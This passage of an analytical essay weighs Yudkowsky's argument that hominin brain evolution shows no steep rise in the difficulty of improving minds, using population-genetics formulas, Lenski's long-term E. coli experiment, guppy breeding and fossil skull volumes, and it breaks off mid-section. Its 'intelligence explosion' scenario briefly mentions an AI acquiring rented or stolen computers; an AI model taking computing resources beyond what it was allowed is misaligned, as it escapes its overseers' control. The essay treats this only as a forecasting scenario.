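# Evolution as a search without insight: did better brains become harder to find?

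## The argument and the ideas it needs

Natural selection produced the human brain without a plan or any understanding of brains. Some forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) treat this history as evidence about machines. They argue that our ancestors' brains kept improving over several million years, and that the later improvements did not take much longer to arrive than the earlier ones. So minds do not seem to get steeply harder to improve as they approach the human level. If so, AI systems that take over designing better AI systems have no obvious reason to get stuck at that level.

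The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the argument most fully in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The report also draws on chess programs, computer chips and economic growth, but evolution has a special place in it because in 2013 evolution provided the only record of minds going from roughly an ape's level to a human's.

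### From Good's machine to the question of returns

The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than the evolutionary argument for it. In a 1965 paper, the British statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

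Good showed that the machine could design a better successor, but not how much better. Suppose the first machine produces a successor ten points higher on some scale, the successor adds five points, the next machine two and a half, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but the total gain never exceeds twenty points. An explosion requires that the gains not shrink like this. The missing assumption is that a given increase in a designer's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, called this the "proportionality thesis."

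Economists would say that Good left out the returns, meaning the improvement that each unit of effort or resource produces. Returns diminish when each further unit produces less than the last, as when the first hour of tidying a room does more than the fifth. They are linear when each unit produces the same amount, as with a bricklayer extending a wall at a steady pace. They accelerate when each unit produces more than the last. Someone learning to read a foreign language gets more out of the thousandth page than the first, because the earlier pages taught the words. The marginal return is the gain from one more unit at any given point.

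*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a long exchange of blog posts from late 2008 in which Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about these matters. "Foom" is their word for a very fast rise in machine ability. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help to improve its own tools, and which plans to continue in private until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this could work. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who proposed something similar in 1962 and whose team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without having displaced any competitors. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a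 large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky put more weight on how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into the competitor itself, which he thought explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not.

Evolution entered the debate as a precedent for AI. In *Surprised by Brains* (2008), Yudkowsky has two onlookers dispute what brains will do in a world where natural selection has so far done all the designing. The sceptic grants brains perhaps a 50 per cent advantage in speed and points out that animals have had them for hundreds of millions of years to no great effect. The believer expects an advantage closer to a thousandfold. The story illustrates well how badly past rates of progress can predict later ones, but everyone already knows how it ends, and it cannot show that AI will bring a similar jump.

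The claim about returns appears in Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff*, a post of 2 December 2008. He wrote that constant selection pressure had improved hominid brains at a rate that was "roughly, linear or accelerating". He also wrote that the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests" a threshold, where a few last changes make a mind far more powerful. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless brains improved steadily while their owners' abilities jumped. Yudkowsky allowed that perhaps none of this applies to AI that human programmers build.

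Announcing the 2013 report, Yudkowsky, in *New report*, described it as the compact and, he hoped, more coherent successor to the debate.

### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

The report uses k, a number from nuclear physics, to compare views about returns. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by causing fissions. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The first human-made critical pile, in Chicago in December 1942, ran at k = 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes.

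The pace was gentle because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. The prompt neutrons alone gave a k of only 0.9946. If they had given 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The outcome therefore depends on both whether k exceeds 1 and how long each round of reinvestment takes. For minds, k is a metaphor for how much further improvement one unit of improvement brings (in the series of ten, five and two and a half points above, it is one half). Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy from uranium to intelligence.

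He sketches three cases. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. The idea is that most search spaces are exponentially large and the easy improvements are found first, so w units of work yield only log(w) units of improvement. Reinvesting that improvement then barely helps. With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work yield 6.908 units of improvement. Adding those to the original work raises the yield to 6.915, and the next round adds less than 0.00001. Machines as able as the mathematician John von Neumann might still exist, but millions of them would accomplish only logarithmically more than one, and humans would remain cheaper for most skilled work.

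In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, k is slightly above 1. The world economy has behaved this way for decades, growing roughly exponentially as people reinvest wealth and discoveries. AI gradually joins this process and the economy speeds up, but no single system contributes more than a small share of the total. Yudkowsky attributes this general view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed the description. Hanson himself forecast doubling times of between a month and a year.

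In the "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 even for prompt reinvestment. An AI puts its gains straight into better algorithms and more rented or stolen computers, without waiting for new chip factories. Yudkowsky's first evidence for this case is that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it did to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. In a footnote, he calls this "incredibly oversimplified".

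If the fact is correct, it is evidence against the fizzle, whose central assumption is that equal gains require exponentially more effort. It is much less help in distinguishing combustion from explosion. For that, Yudkowsky relies on the observation that as humans developed farming, science and computing, they never had a way to use their gains to get larger brains, faster neurons or better neural algorithms, whereas an AI would.

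### The premises

Yudkowsky spreads the evolutionary reasoning over several sections of the report. Put in order, with the step to AI made explicit, it comes to this:

1. Natural selection is an undirected search. Random genetic changes arise, the ones that help their bearers to leave offspring tend to spread, and no foresight guides any of it.
2. The character of the search stayed roughly constant over mammalian evolution. Nothing as important as the much earlier origin of sexual reproduction came along to make it more powerful.
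3. The brains of hominins (humans and all extinct species closer to us than to chimpanzees) kept improving, and no step took far longer than the one before.
4. So the difficulty of improving minds does not rise steeply on the way up to the human level.
5. Where the slope was gentle for blind selection it will be gentle for a designer that can plan, and it does not suddenly steepen just past the human level.
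6. So AI systems that do the work of improving AI should not stall there.

The conclusion in the fourth line needs more than a steady record of improvement, and explaining why requires a few terms. An optimisation process searches among possible designs and keeps those that score better, whether or not anything in it understands the designs. Natural selection and pigeon breeding are both examples. In natural selection the score is fitness, the expected number of surviving offspring that a heritable trait gives its bearer, relative to the population average. If garden birds raise two surviving chicks on average, and birds that startle easily at cats raise 2.06, then startling easily has a fitness of 1.03, an advantage of 3 per cent.

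Greater intelligence need not improve fitness at all. Selection pressure on intelligence is how strongly differences in cognitive ability affect fitness, and it varies over time and between species. Yudkowsky remarks that competition among humans is much more likely than competition among scorpions to depend on intelligence rather than armour. Cumulative selection is this pressure added up over the generations, and it is the true measure of search effort.

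Fossils show only how long brains took to improve. Steady improvement shows that better brains did not become much harder to find only if the selection pressure on intelligence did not grow much. Similarly, a cyclist who holds a steady speed may be on level ground, or may be climbing and pedalling harder. In 2008 Yudkowsky called the pressure constant. By 2013 he thought it had probably increased, perhaps by a lot, but he still argued that better brains had not become much harder to find. This is the most important change between the two versions of his argument, because it opens a simple reading of the fossil record to dispute.

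"Improving" can also mean either adding resources or improving design. A delivery firm can deliver more parcels by buying vans, which adds resources, or by planning better routes, which improves design. In a brain, the resources are neurons and energy; in an AI system, they are computing power. Design is how the hardware is organised and what it computes, which in AI means the algorithms. Yudkowsky's chess figures illustrate the difference. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of around 2,700 and ran on 11.8 billion operations per second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion. It played far better with about a fifth of the resources, so the gain came from design. Hominin evolution changed both resources and design at once, so a gentle slope for the two together need not mean a gentle slope for either one alone.

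The argument depends most on the fifth premise, which has the least evidence behind it. Yudkowsky thinks designers have it easier because they can reach designs that selection almost never finds. Freely rotating wheels are highly efficient, yet they have evolved only a handful of times because useful intermediate forms are rare. An engineer can hold the whole wheel in mind and adjust it. The evolutionary record offers no evidence about intelligence above the human level, because it stops at us. Yudkowsky argues that nobody has given a reason why the difficulty should start rising sharply at exactly that point, and that human minds look far from optimal, since most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. This is reasonable, but it mostly shifts the burden of proof to those who expect such a rise.

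Others reject the comparison with evolution. Pope (2023) wrote *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* in response to predictions of a sudden jump in AI ability. He points out that everything animals learn in their lifetimes is lost when their generation dies, leaving only a slight shift in the balance of inherited traits. He therefore considers the way evolution led to human abilities a bad analogy for the way training leads to AI abilities. How much this weakens the argument about slope depends on how much of the human gain came from better brains and how much from finding ways to keep what earlier generations had learned.

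### A different argument from the same fact

The premises above concern how difficulty changes along the path. A simpler argument concerns only whether human intelligence can be built at all. Chalmers defended a version of it in 2010, arguing that because a blind process produced human intelligence, engineers who can plan should be able to produce it too, probably before very long. The only example this argument needs is human intelligence itself.

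Yudkowsky cites a naive estimate that selection went through between 10^30 and 10^40 organisms before it arrived at humans. He takes the fact that selection produced humans as a limit on how sophisticated a process has to be, in principle, to produce a human-level mind. That is fair, but it sets no useful limit on how much search the process needs.

Either of the two claims could be true without the other. Human-level AI might be feasible while each further improvement takes ten times as much work as the last, in which case progress would stall soon after AI reached human level. Or reaching the intelligence of an ape might be extremely hard and the rest comparatively easy, in which case AI would take a long time to arrive but then advance quickly. To distinguish these cases, we need evidence from several stages in the evolution of intelligence, not just the fact that some intelligence evolved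 somewhere.

### Three names on a timeline

The points that Yudkowsky uses are three groups of hominins. The dates here are the usual approximate ones for the earliest known fossils.

| Group | Earliest fossils | Description |
|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus* | about 4.2 million years ago | Upright-walking African hominins with brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's |
| *Homo erectus* | about 2 million years ago | Taller, larger-brained makers of stone tools who spread from Africa into Asia |
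| *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 years ago | The species of all living people |

Yudkowsky's figures are rounder, 3.2 million years for the first interval and 1.8 million for the second, which puts his starting point about 5 million years ago. The difference hardly affects his argument. The second interval lasted less than 2 million years on either set of figures. If it had taken ten times as long as the first, it would have lasted 32 million years on his figures and about 22 million on the dates in the table.

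Yudkowsky himself raises the objection that anthropologists classify fossils by anatomy, not intelligence, so far more cognitive improvement may have happened on the way to *Homo erectus* than after it. Nobody can test the intelligence of *Homo erectus* directly, but he answers that the other traces (throat shapes suited to speech, preserved tools and campfires, and brain size) look linear or moderately better than linear over time. He admits to some hand-waving here.

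Even on favorable assumptions, the three names tell us little, because they mark only two intervals and so give a single ratio. That ratio makes a tenfold rise in difficulty look unlikely, provided the steps were of similar size and selection for intelligence did not increase sharply. But the dates are so rough that we could miss a milder rise, with each step 50% harder than the last. Detecting it would take a much longer series of measurements, and the best candidate is the size of fossil skulls.

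## How natural selection searches, and what experiments measure

Skull sizes can show how quickly evolution produced bigger brains. To judge whether better brains were getting harder to find, we also need to know how much searching natural selection can do in the time available. Population genetics has two short formulas for estimating this. We need experiments to learn how the gains change as a search goes on, and the most useful experiments so far used bacteria and fish.

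### One round of the search

Suppose a copying error in one child's DNA makes some of her brain cells form slightly more connections. Most such errors, or mutations, do nothing or cause harm, but this one makes her a little better at remembering where food grows. People who carry the variant leave 3 per cent more surviving offspring than the population average. Each of her children has an even chance of inheriting it, along with a new mix of other variants, because sexual reproduction reshuffles the parents' variants in every generation, a process called recombination. Over many generations the variant may become more common until everyone carries it, which is called fixation.

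Natural selection is a wasteful way to search. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012), a paper on what human evolution can tell us about the prospects for AI, gives several reasons. Mutations that always kill keep arising as often as before, and the failure of a hundred similar mutations doesn't make the next one less likely. Much of the selection acts on traits that have little to do with intelligence, such as immune defenses against constantly evolving parasites. Better brains also use more energy and take longer to mature, so where most animals die young, a smarter animal may well leave fewer offspring.

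### The odds and the waiting time

Yudkowsky uses two standard approximations to estimate how likely a beneficial mutation is to spread and how long it takes. If a new mutation gives its bearer a fitness of 1 + s, where the population average is 1, its chance of reaching fixation is about 2s. If it does reach fixation, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the number of individuals in the population and ln is the natural logarithm.

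The chance is low because the variant starts out in a single individual, who may die in an accident or have no children. If each copy of the variant leaves 1 + s copies on average, and the actual number varies randomly with a Poisson distribution (the usual assumption), then the chance p that the line never dies out satisfies 1 − p = e^(−(1+s)p). For small s, p is close to 2s. Once the variant is established, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of about 1 + s per generation. The ratio has to go from roughly 1 to N to roughly N to 1, a factor of N², which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations.

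In Yudkowsky's example, a mutation has an advantage of 3 per cent in a population of 500,000. The natural logarithm of 500,000 is 13.12, so the mutation takes 2 × 13.12 / 0.03, or 875 generations, to spread. Its chance of fixation is 6 per cent, so even a mutation this useful disappears 94 times out of 100, and on average it has to arise about 17 times to spread once. Population size has little effect on the time, which depends only on its logarithm. With only 10,000 individuals, the spread would still take 614 generations.

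The last column below shows how many such steps would fit, one after another, in the time since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yudkowsky puts that time at "a few hundred thousand generations", and the column uses 300,000.

| Advantage (s) | Chance of fixation | Generations to fixation | Steps end to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 343 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,624 | 114 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,748 | 34 |
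| 0.1% | 0.2% | 26,245 | 11 |

These counts are rough. Assuming that the next useful mutation is always available as soon as the last has finished spreading makes them too high. But they also leave out some overlap, because a step can begin once the previous mutation is common. A mutation reaches half the population in half the time it takes to spread fully, so starting the next step then would double the top figure to nearly 700. Either way, the count is in the hundreds for advantages of 3 per cent, which are large for evolution, and in the tens for more modest ones.

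### Which steps have to wait

Improvements can spread at the same time unless one depends on another. Suppose variant A makes nerve fibres grow into a new part of the brain, and variant B strengthens the signals those fibres carry. While A is rare, nearly every B mutation arises in someone without the fibres, where it has no effect. If A and B do occur in the same person, recombination soon separates them in that person's descendants. Selection for B therefore starts only once A is common. If a third variant, C, depends on both, selection for C starts only once both are common. The few hundred steps above are a limit on the length of such a chain of dependent variants.

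Variants that don't depend on each other can spread at the same time. One may improve digestion while another improves night vision, and recombination brings them together in the same descendants. If fifty were spreading at once, about 17,000 changes would spread in 300,000 generations, but the longest chain in which each change depends on the one before would still have only about 340. Yudkowsky compares the result to a deep, still pool of shared machinery with a froth of independent improvements on its surface.

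He uses this to explain why the human brain looks much like a larger chimpanzee brain, even if selection on hominin brains became much stronger for millions of years. If evolution has to redesign complex machinery in sequence, there was not enough time to produce a largely new organ, however strong the selection. I think this is right, but it does not show whether the changes that did occur were getting harder to find.

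Yudkowsky also uses the formulas to argue that the benefit per mutation cannot have fallen very far. If each new mutation had brought a much smaller advantage than the last, the mutations would soon have been too weak to spread, and evolution would have stalled.

Even with this limit, a variant with an advantage of less than 0.01 per cent can reach fixation within 300,000 generations in a population of 500,000. The typical advantage could therefore have fallen thirtyfold, from 3 per cent to 0.1 per cent, without stopping evolution. But evolution would have been far slower unless many more variants were spreading in parallel, so Yudkowsky can fairly ask where the slowdown is. A harder problem for him is that good mutations could become rarer without becoming weaker. Every mutation that reached fixation would then look as good as the earlier ones, and the growing difficulty would show up only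 as longer waits between them. Also, s measures an advantage in offspring, not in cognition. As Yudkowsky himself points out, a small cognitive gain may bring a large advantage in offspring if, say, mates compete to choose the cleverest partner.

Natural selection hardly ever reaches some designs, such as the freely rotating wheel. One exception is ATP synthase, a rotating molecular machine that supplies cells with chemical energy and may have been under stronger selection for efficiency than almost anything else in biology. But molecules assemble themselves, while an animal would have to grow a wheel from living tissue, and a partly detached limb would be a handicap along the way. Similarly, there may be much better ways to arrange a brain, but with every route to them leading through worse brains. Programmers can now give an evolutionary search a little foresight by having a language model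 propose the mutations.

### The case for evolution as a strong searcher

Evolution is a much larger search than following one mutation in one species suggests. Shulman and Bostrom cite estimates of 4 to 6 × 10^30 bacteria and similar single-celled organisms alive today, and 10^19 insects. A mutation with a one-in-a-billion chance of arising per birth would appear in vast numbers of insects every generation. Evolution also tests each organism against real conditions, such as weather and predators, without using any computing power, whereas anyone who wants to evolve an intelligent program has to build the test as well.

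Evolution may also have found building blocks that suit blind search. A bacterium's metabolism is a set of enzymes that turn the available food into whatever the cell needs, and many different sets can do the same job. A cell can therefore swap enzymes without dying, and its descendants can move from one working set to another until a small change produces something new. The drawback is that cells make many more enzymes than they need at any given moment. Animals don't carry spare bones for future use, and skeletons change more slowly than metabolisms do. Hanson has conjectured that the human brain might be like metabolism, a very large collection of mental tools that can connect in many ways. This would help explain why some people manage well after losing a large part of the brain.

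If Hanson is right, brains may have improved steadily because evolution had, over hundreds of millions of years, arrived at a basic design that was unusually easy to improve. That would complicate the argument about AI, because AI systems with a different kind of design might or might not improve as steadily.

The point about huge populations applies much less to the last few million years of hominin evolution, which involved only a tiny fraction of the world's animal neurons. Before farming there were fewer than 10^7 humans, each with fewer than 10^11 neurons. That makes fewer than 10^18 human neurons, compared with the roughly 10^25 that Shulman and Bostrom estimate for all animals.

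### What it would cost to run the search again

Shulman and Bostrom ask whether programmers could get human-level AI by replaying evolution on a computer. They leave out everything before nervous systems, arguing that an engineer with electricity does not have to reinvent the chemistry of the cell. They then imagine a computer simulating 10^25 neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year.

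The amount of computation needed depends on how closely the simulation has to follow real neurons. A very simple model takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations to simulate one neuron for one second. A model with realistic electrical behaviour takes 1,200,000, and more detailed ones take thousands of times more. Shulman and Bostrom estimate a total of 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second. The low end seems optimistic, since the least demanding models they mention would give something closer to 10^34. The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10^16. Ordinary computers had recently been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times faster, so another century at that pace would not have closed the gap.

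In a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra used a total of about 10^41 operations for all of evolution. Shulman and Bostrom instead give the rate a computer must sustain for a year. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so their range is about 10^38 to 10^51 operations in total, with Cotra's figure towards the lower end.

Programmers replaying evolution could select for intelligence alone and use short tests instead of whole lifetimes. Shulman and Bostrom think such shortcuts could enormously reduce the number of operations needed, but they can't say whether the reduction would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Because the uncertainty is so wide, the estimate provides little more than a rough upper limit on how hard it is to reach human-level AI.

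We can apply the same arithmetic to the last stretch alone, from ape to human. With 10^18 neurons, 7 million years and the simple model of a neuron, replaying hominin evolution in a year would take about 7 × 10^27 operations per second, compared with 10^37 for all nervous systems over a billion years. The last stretch would account for less than a billionth of the total. This supports the idea that it was comparatively easy, provided that neurons simulated are a fair measure of search. They may well not be, since most insects were not under much selection to become cleverer.

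### Measuring returns in a flask

Nobody can rerun hominin evolution, but the microbiologist Richard Lenski has been studying evolution in flasks since 1988. He started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a common ancestor. Every day his laboratory moves a hundredth of each culture into fresh liquid containing a little glucose, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Temperature and food stay the same throughout.

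The laboratory freezes a sample every 500 generations, and the bacteria survive freezing, so researchers can thaw an ancestor and let it compete with its distant descendants in the same flask. They define fitness as the ratio of the two growth rates during this competition. The experiment is close to ideal for studying whether returns diminish, because the selection pressure is nearly constant and the generations are easy to count.

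The returns diminish. Lenski, in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, describes large steps during the first 2,000 generations or so, followed by a substantial slowdown. The interesting question was whether progress was heading for a ceiling. In a 2013 paper, *Long-term dynamics of adaptation in asexual populations*, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. With w for fitness relative to the ancestor and t for generations, the curves were

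- a hyperbola, w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431), which never rises above about 1.70;
- a power law, w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095, which slows down but has no upper limit.

The power law fitted better than the hyperbola. When the researchers fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law also predicted the later results accurately, while the hyperbola underestimated them.

Under the power law, fitness has no ceiling but rises more and more slowly, by 46 per cent in the first 10,000 generations and by less than 2 per cent between generations 50,000 and 60,000. Each further gain of 10 per cent multiplies the total number of generations by about 2.7, so a population at generation 10,000 would gain its next 10 per cent by about generation 27,600, and the one after that by about generation 75,600. This closely resembles the "fizzle" case, in which equal gains require exponentially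 more effort.

Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested the power law on new data. They ran more than 1,100 competitions with bacteria from nine of the twelve populations at generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. Fitness rose by 5.1 per cent over those 20,000 generations, compared with the 3.9 per cent predicted by the power law and the 1.3 per cent predicted by the hyperbola. The gain was 2.4 per cent in the first half and 2.7 per cent in the second, which shows no sign of slowing, but the predicted slowdown was too small for the experiment to detect reliably. If the power law is wrong, it probably predicts slightly too small a gain.

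The average also hides differences among the populations. Three of the nine had evolved mutation rates about a hundred times higher than the ancestor's, and they were the fittest at every point. Another population had the lowest fitness, and so the most room to improve, yet it gained the least over the 20,000 generations. Lenski and colleagues think it had got stuck in a region of possible designs that offered fewer improvements. How fast returns diminish evidently depends on a population's earlier evolution, even when the environment and the starting point are the same.

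One of the twelve populations evolved the ability to live on citrate, which was in the liquid all along but which the ancestor could not use for growth. Lenski and colleagues reasonably excluded this population from the analysis, because the standard competitions no longer give meaningful results for it. The power law therefore describes the steady refinement of an existing way of life and leaves out the most striking thing that happened in the experiment. That omission matters if human intelligence came from a rare discovery.

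### Why the same mutation helps less

Two effects produce the power law in the model that Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski proposed. First, the bacteria in these flasks do not have sex, so two good mutations in different cells cannot combine. The cells' descendants compete instead, and one of the mutations is usually lost. Second, a given good mutation helps a bacterium less if the bacterium is already fit. Biologists call this diminishing-returns epistasis; epistasis means that the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present.

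Chou et al. (2011) measured this effect in another bacterium, *Methylobacterium extorquens*. They put beneficial mutations from four places in the genome into strains of differing fitness. At three of the four places, the proportional benefit shrank consistently as the receiving strain got fitter. The mutations had arisen during 600 generations of evolution in an engineered strain, and according to *Epistasis from functional dependence of fitness on underlying traits*, they worked either by improving metabolism or by reducing the burden of making proteins. A simple model that subtracted this burden from the metabolic benefit was enough to predict the fitness of strains with several mutations.

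Khan et al. ran a similar experiment in 2011 with the first five mutations to reach fixation in an *E. coli* population. The larger the expected benefit of combining mutations, the further the actual benefit fell short. But one of the five tended to make the others more beneficial, so diminishing returns, which people sometimes call a law, has exceptions.

A search can slow down because of how enzymes interact. Many enzymes work in sequence, and *Epistasis*, a paper from 2026, describes how speeding up one helps until the next can't keep up, after which further improvements to the first do almost nothing. A search can also slow down without any such interaction, because it uses up a limited stock of good mutations.

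The pattern extends well beyond these two species. *Epistasis and evolution*, a review, reports slowing adaptation in yeast and in viruses that infect bacteria, and Schoustra, Hwang and colleagues (2016), in *Diminishing-returns epistasis among random beneficial mutations in a multicellular fungus*, found diminishing returns in the mould *Aspergillus nidulans*. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, show that whether two mutations seem to interact can depend on whether one calculates fitness per generation or per daily cycle of growth. But when they reanalysed Lenski's competitions, both measures gave the same long-term trend. The slowdown therefore seems well supported, while claims about particular pairs of mutations need more care.

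### Do flasks stand for brains?

If hominin brains had improved the way Lenski's bacteria did, each further gain of the same size should have taken several times longer than the one before. Yudkowsky's argument depends on the claim that this did not happen. Anyone who accepts both the experiments and his reading of the fossils has to explain why brains improved differently, and the explanation matters for AI.

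The most obvious difference is that conditions in the flask stay the same. Bacteria that have adapted to daily glucose at 37°C have solved most of the problem, and only refinements remain. The problem hominins faced kept changing, because climate and prey changed and, above all, other hominins got smarter. A brain good enough for one generation may be mediocre a thousand generations later. This would keep improvements valuable, but it would also mean that the growing demand for better brains was hiding how much harder they had become to find. Yudkowsky's argument has to rule out that possibility.

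A second difference is that the experiments measure fitness as growth rate, which is limited by how fast a cell can copy itself. Lenski and colleagues note that even after millions of generations, the power law predicts only growth rates that some bacteria already reach under ideal conditions. We know of no comparable limit on intelligence anywhere near the human level. There is also no way to convert a 5 per cent gain in growth rate into an amount of cognitive improvement, so we can't simply apply the exponent of 0.095 to minds.

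Sex should also have made the search faster for hominins, because it could combine good mutations that would have competed with each other in the flasks of bacteria. But it doesn't stop the benefit of each successive mutation from shrinking, and fungi that reproduce sexually show the same pattern.

Given these experiments, I think we should expect diminishing returns when selection keeps refining one thing under constant conditions. The evidence for this is much better than any evidence we have about extinct hominins. Brains may be an exception because they face an open-ended problem, but the burden of proof is now on anyone who claims that they are.

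### Breeding fish for bigger brains

In the one experiment on brains themselves, Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues in Uppsala bred guppies, small tropical fish, for brain size. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes the procedure. The researchers started with three groups of 75 breeding pairs. They could weigh a brain only by dissection, so they let each pair produce at least two broods and then killed the parents. They compared each brain's weight with the weight expected for a fish of that length. In each group, offspring of the top quarter of pairs by relative brain size founded a large-brained line, and offspring of the bottom quarter founded a small-brained line, making six lines in all. In later generations, the researchers kept the offspring of the 30 most extreme pairs in each line.

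Selection worked fast. After two generations, the large-brained lines had relative brain sizes 9 per cent above those of the small-brained lines, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*. *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size* gives a difference of 13.6 per cent for the fourth generation and about 12.5 per cent for the fifth. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* gives 15.4 per cent for the fifth generation, along with a difference of 11.9 per cent in the number of neurons. These figures can't establish whether selection had diminishing returns. The difference in brain size grew about twice as much in the first two generations as in the next two, but the two measurements for the fifth generation are about three percentage points apart.

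*The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) reports that large-brained female fish did better in a learning task, and defends this conclusion against the biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe, who doubted that the result showed better learning. *A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) reports that large-brained males were faster to learn the way through a maze to a female. In a later test, 96 females from the seventh generation had to learn which of two options brought food, then relearn it each time the experimenters switched them. Brain size did not predict how the fish went about learning. Bigger brains seem to have helped with some tasks, but nobody has shown that each extra unit of brain helped as much as the one before.

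The experiment did not depend on new mutations, because the wild guppies already carried many variants that affect brain size and selection only had to sort them. If half of the early difference in brain size came from the large-brained lines growing larger, their brains grew by about 2 per cent per generation. At that rate, brain size would triple in 50 generations. Breeders could not expect to sustain this, because the existing variants would run out and the disadvantages of larger brains would increase. But even at a hundredth of the rate, tripling would take only about 5,000 generations. Hominin brains took far longer to grow roughly threefold, which suggests that larger brains were never especially hard for selection to find. For most of that time, their disadvantages probably outweighed their benefits.

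## How brain size changed over time

The fossils show that hominin brains took about three million years to triple in size. Working from a graph in a 2004 book by William Calvin, Yudkowsky described this growth as "either linear or moderately superlinear", where superlinear means that later gains came faster than earlier ones. He did not fit a curve to the data. Several teams have since done so, and they disagree about how steady the growth was.

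### Skulls and dates

Brains don't fossilise, so researchers measure the volume inside the skull, called endocranial volume. The figures below come from *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019). The last column compares each brain with the size expected for an ordinary primate of the same body mass.

| Species | Average volume (cm³) | Skulls | Female body mass (kg) | Excess over expected brain |
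|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 458 | 6 | 30 | 59% |
| *Australopithecus africanus* | 464 | 8 | 30 | 57% |
| *Homo habilis* | 609 | 6 | 32 | 98% |
| *Homo rudolfensis* | 726 | 3 | 51 | 77% |
| *Homo erectus* | 969 | 40 | 57 | 121% |
| Neanderthals | 1,426 | 23 | 65 | 201% |
| *Homo sapiens* (fossils) | 1,478 | 66 | 57 | 238% |

The table leaves out *Paranthropus*, a side branch of heavy-jawed hominins with brains of about 480 to 560 cm³.

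Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* account for 89 of the 152 skulls, and only three are from *Homo rudolfensis*. Brain size also varies a lot between individuals, with a standard deviation among modern people of about 10 per cent of the average, according to *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022). If *Homo rudolfensis* varied as much, an average from three skulls could easily be 6 per cent too high or too low. The dates are uncertain too, typically by 5 to 8 per cent of a fossil's age, or around 100,000 years for a skull 1.5 million years old.

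### Cubic centimetres or per cent

If brain size increases from 450 to 900 cm³ and then, in the same length of time, to 1,350 cm³, its growth is steady in cubic centimetres but slows from 100% to 50% in percentage terms. Gingerich uses logarithms, which turn equal percentage changes into equal distances, because he thinks the important difference between similar brains is proportional. Most other researchers also use logarithms, but nobody knows whether ability rises with each added cubic centimetre or with each doubling.

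Three points show how much the choice matters. *Australopithecus afarensis* had a brain of 458 cm³ about 3.2 million years ago, and the *Homo sapiens* fossils average 1,478 cm³ at an assumed date of 100,000 years ago. The middle point is harder to set, because the 969 cm³ for *Homo erectus* is an average over a species that lasted well over a million years. *Unique Dental Morphology of Homo floresiensis and Its Evolutionary Implications* puts the brain of early *Homo erectus* from Java at about twice that of *Homo floresiensis*, a very small hominin with about 430 cm³. This gives a rough figure of 860 cm³ for early *Homo erectus*.

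| Size and date for *Homo erectus* | cm³ per million years, before → after | Per cent per million years, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 969 cm³, 1.0 million years ago | 232 → 566 | 41% → 60% |
| 860 cm³, 1.5 million years ago | 236 → 441 | 45% → 47% |
| 969 cm³, 2.0 million years ago | 426 → 268 | 87% → 25% |

In the first row, growth accelerates on both scales. In the second, the growth rate nearly doubles in cubic centimetres but hardly changes in per cent, so whether growth accelerated depends on the scale. The third row mistakenly combines the average for the whole species with the date of its earliest fossils. This mistake is easy to make with a timeline of species names, and it makes growth appear to slow sharply on both scales. Three points can't settle whether growth accelerated, because the answer depends too much on where we put the middle one.

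### One long rise or several short ones

Gingerich combined fourteen earlier studies into a single series of 233 skulls from the last 3.2 million years. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of brain size gives average growth of about 52 per cent per million years. But the line starts at 373 cm³, well below the 458 cm³ of *Australopithecus afarensis*, so growth was probably slower at first, even in percentage terms.

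To find out when the pace changed, he grouped the skulls into intervals of 100,000 years, about the precision of the dates, and compared every pair of intervals. If brain size had wandered at random, the typical difference between two samples would grow with the square root of the time between them. Differences that grow faster than this suggest a sustained trend, and differences that grow more slowly suggest that selection was keeping brain size where it was. Gingerich found four phases:

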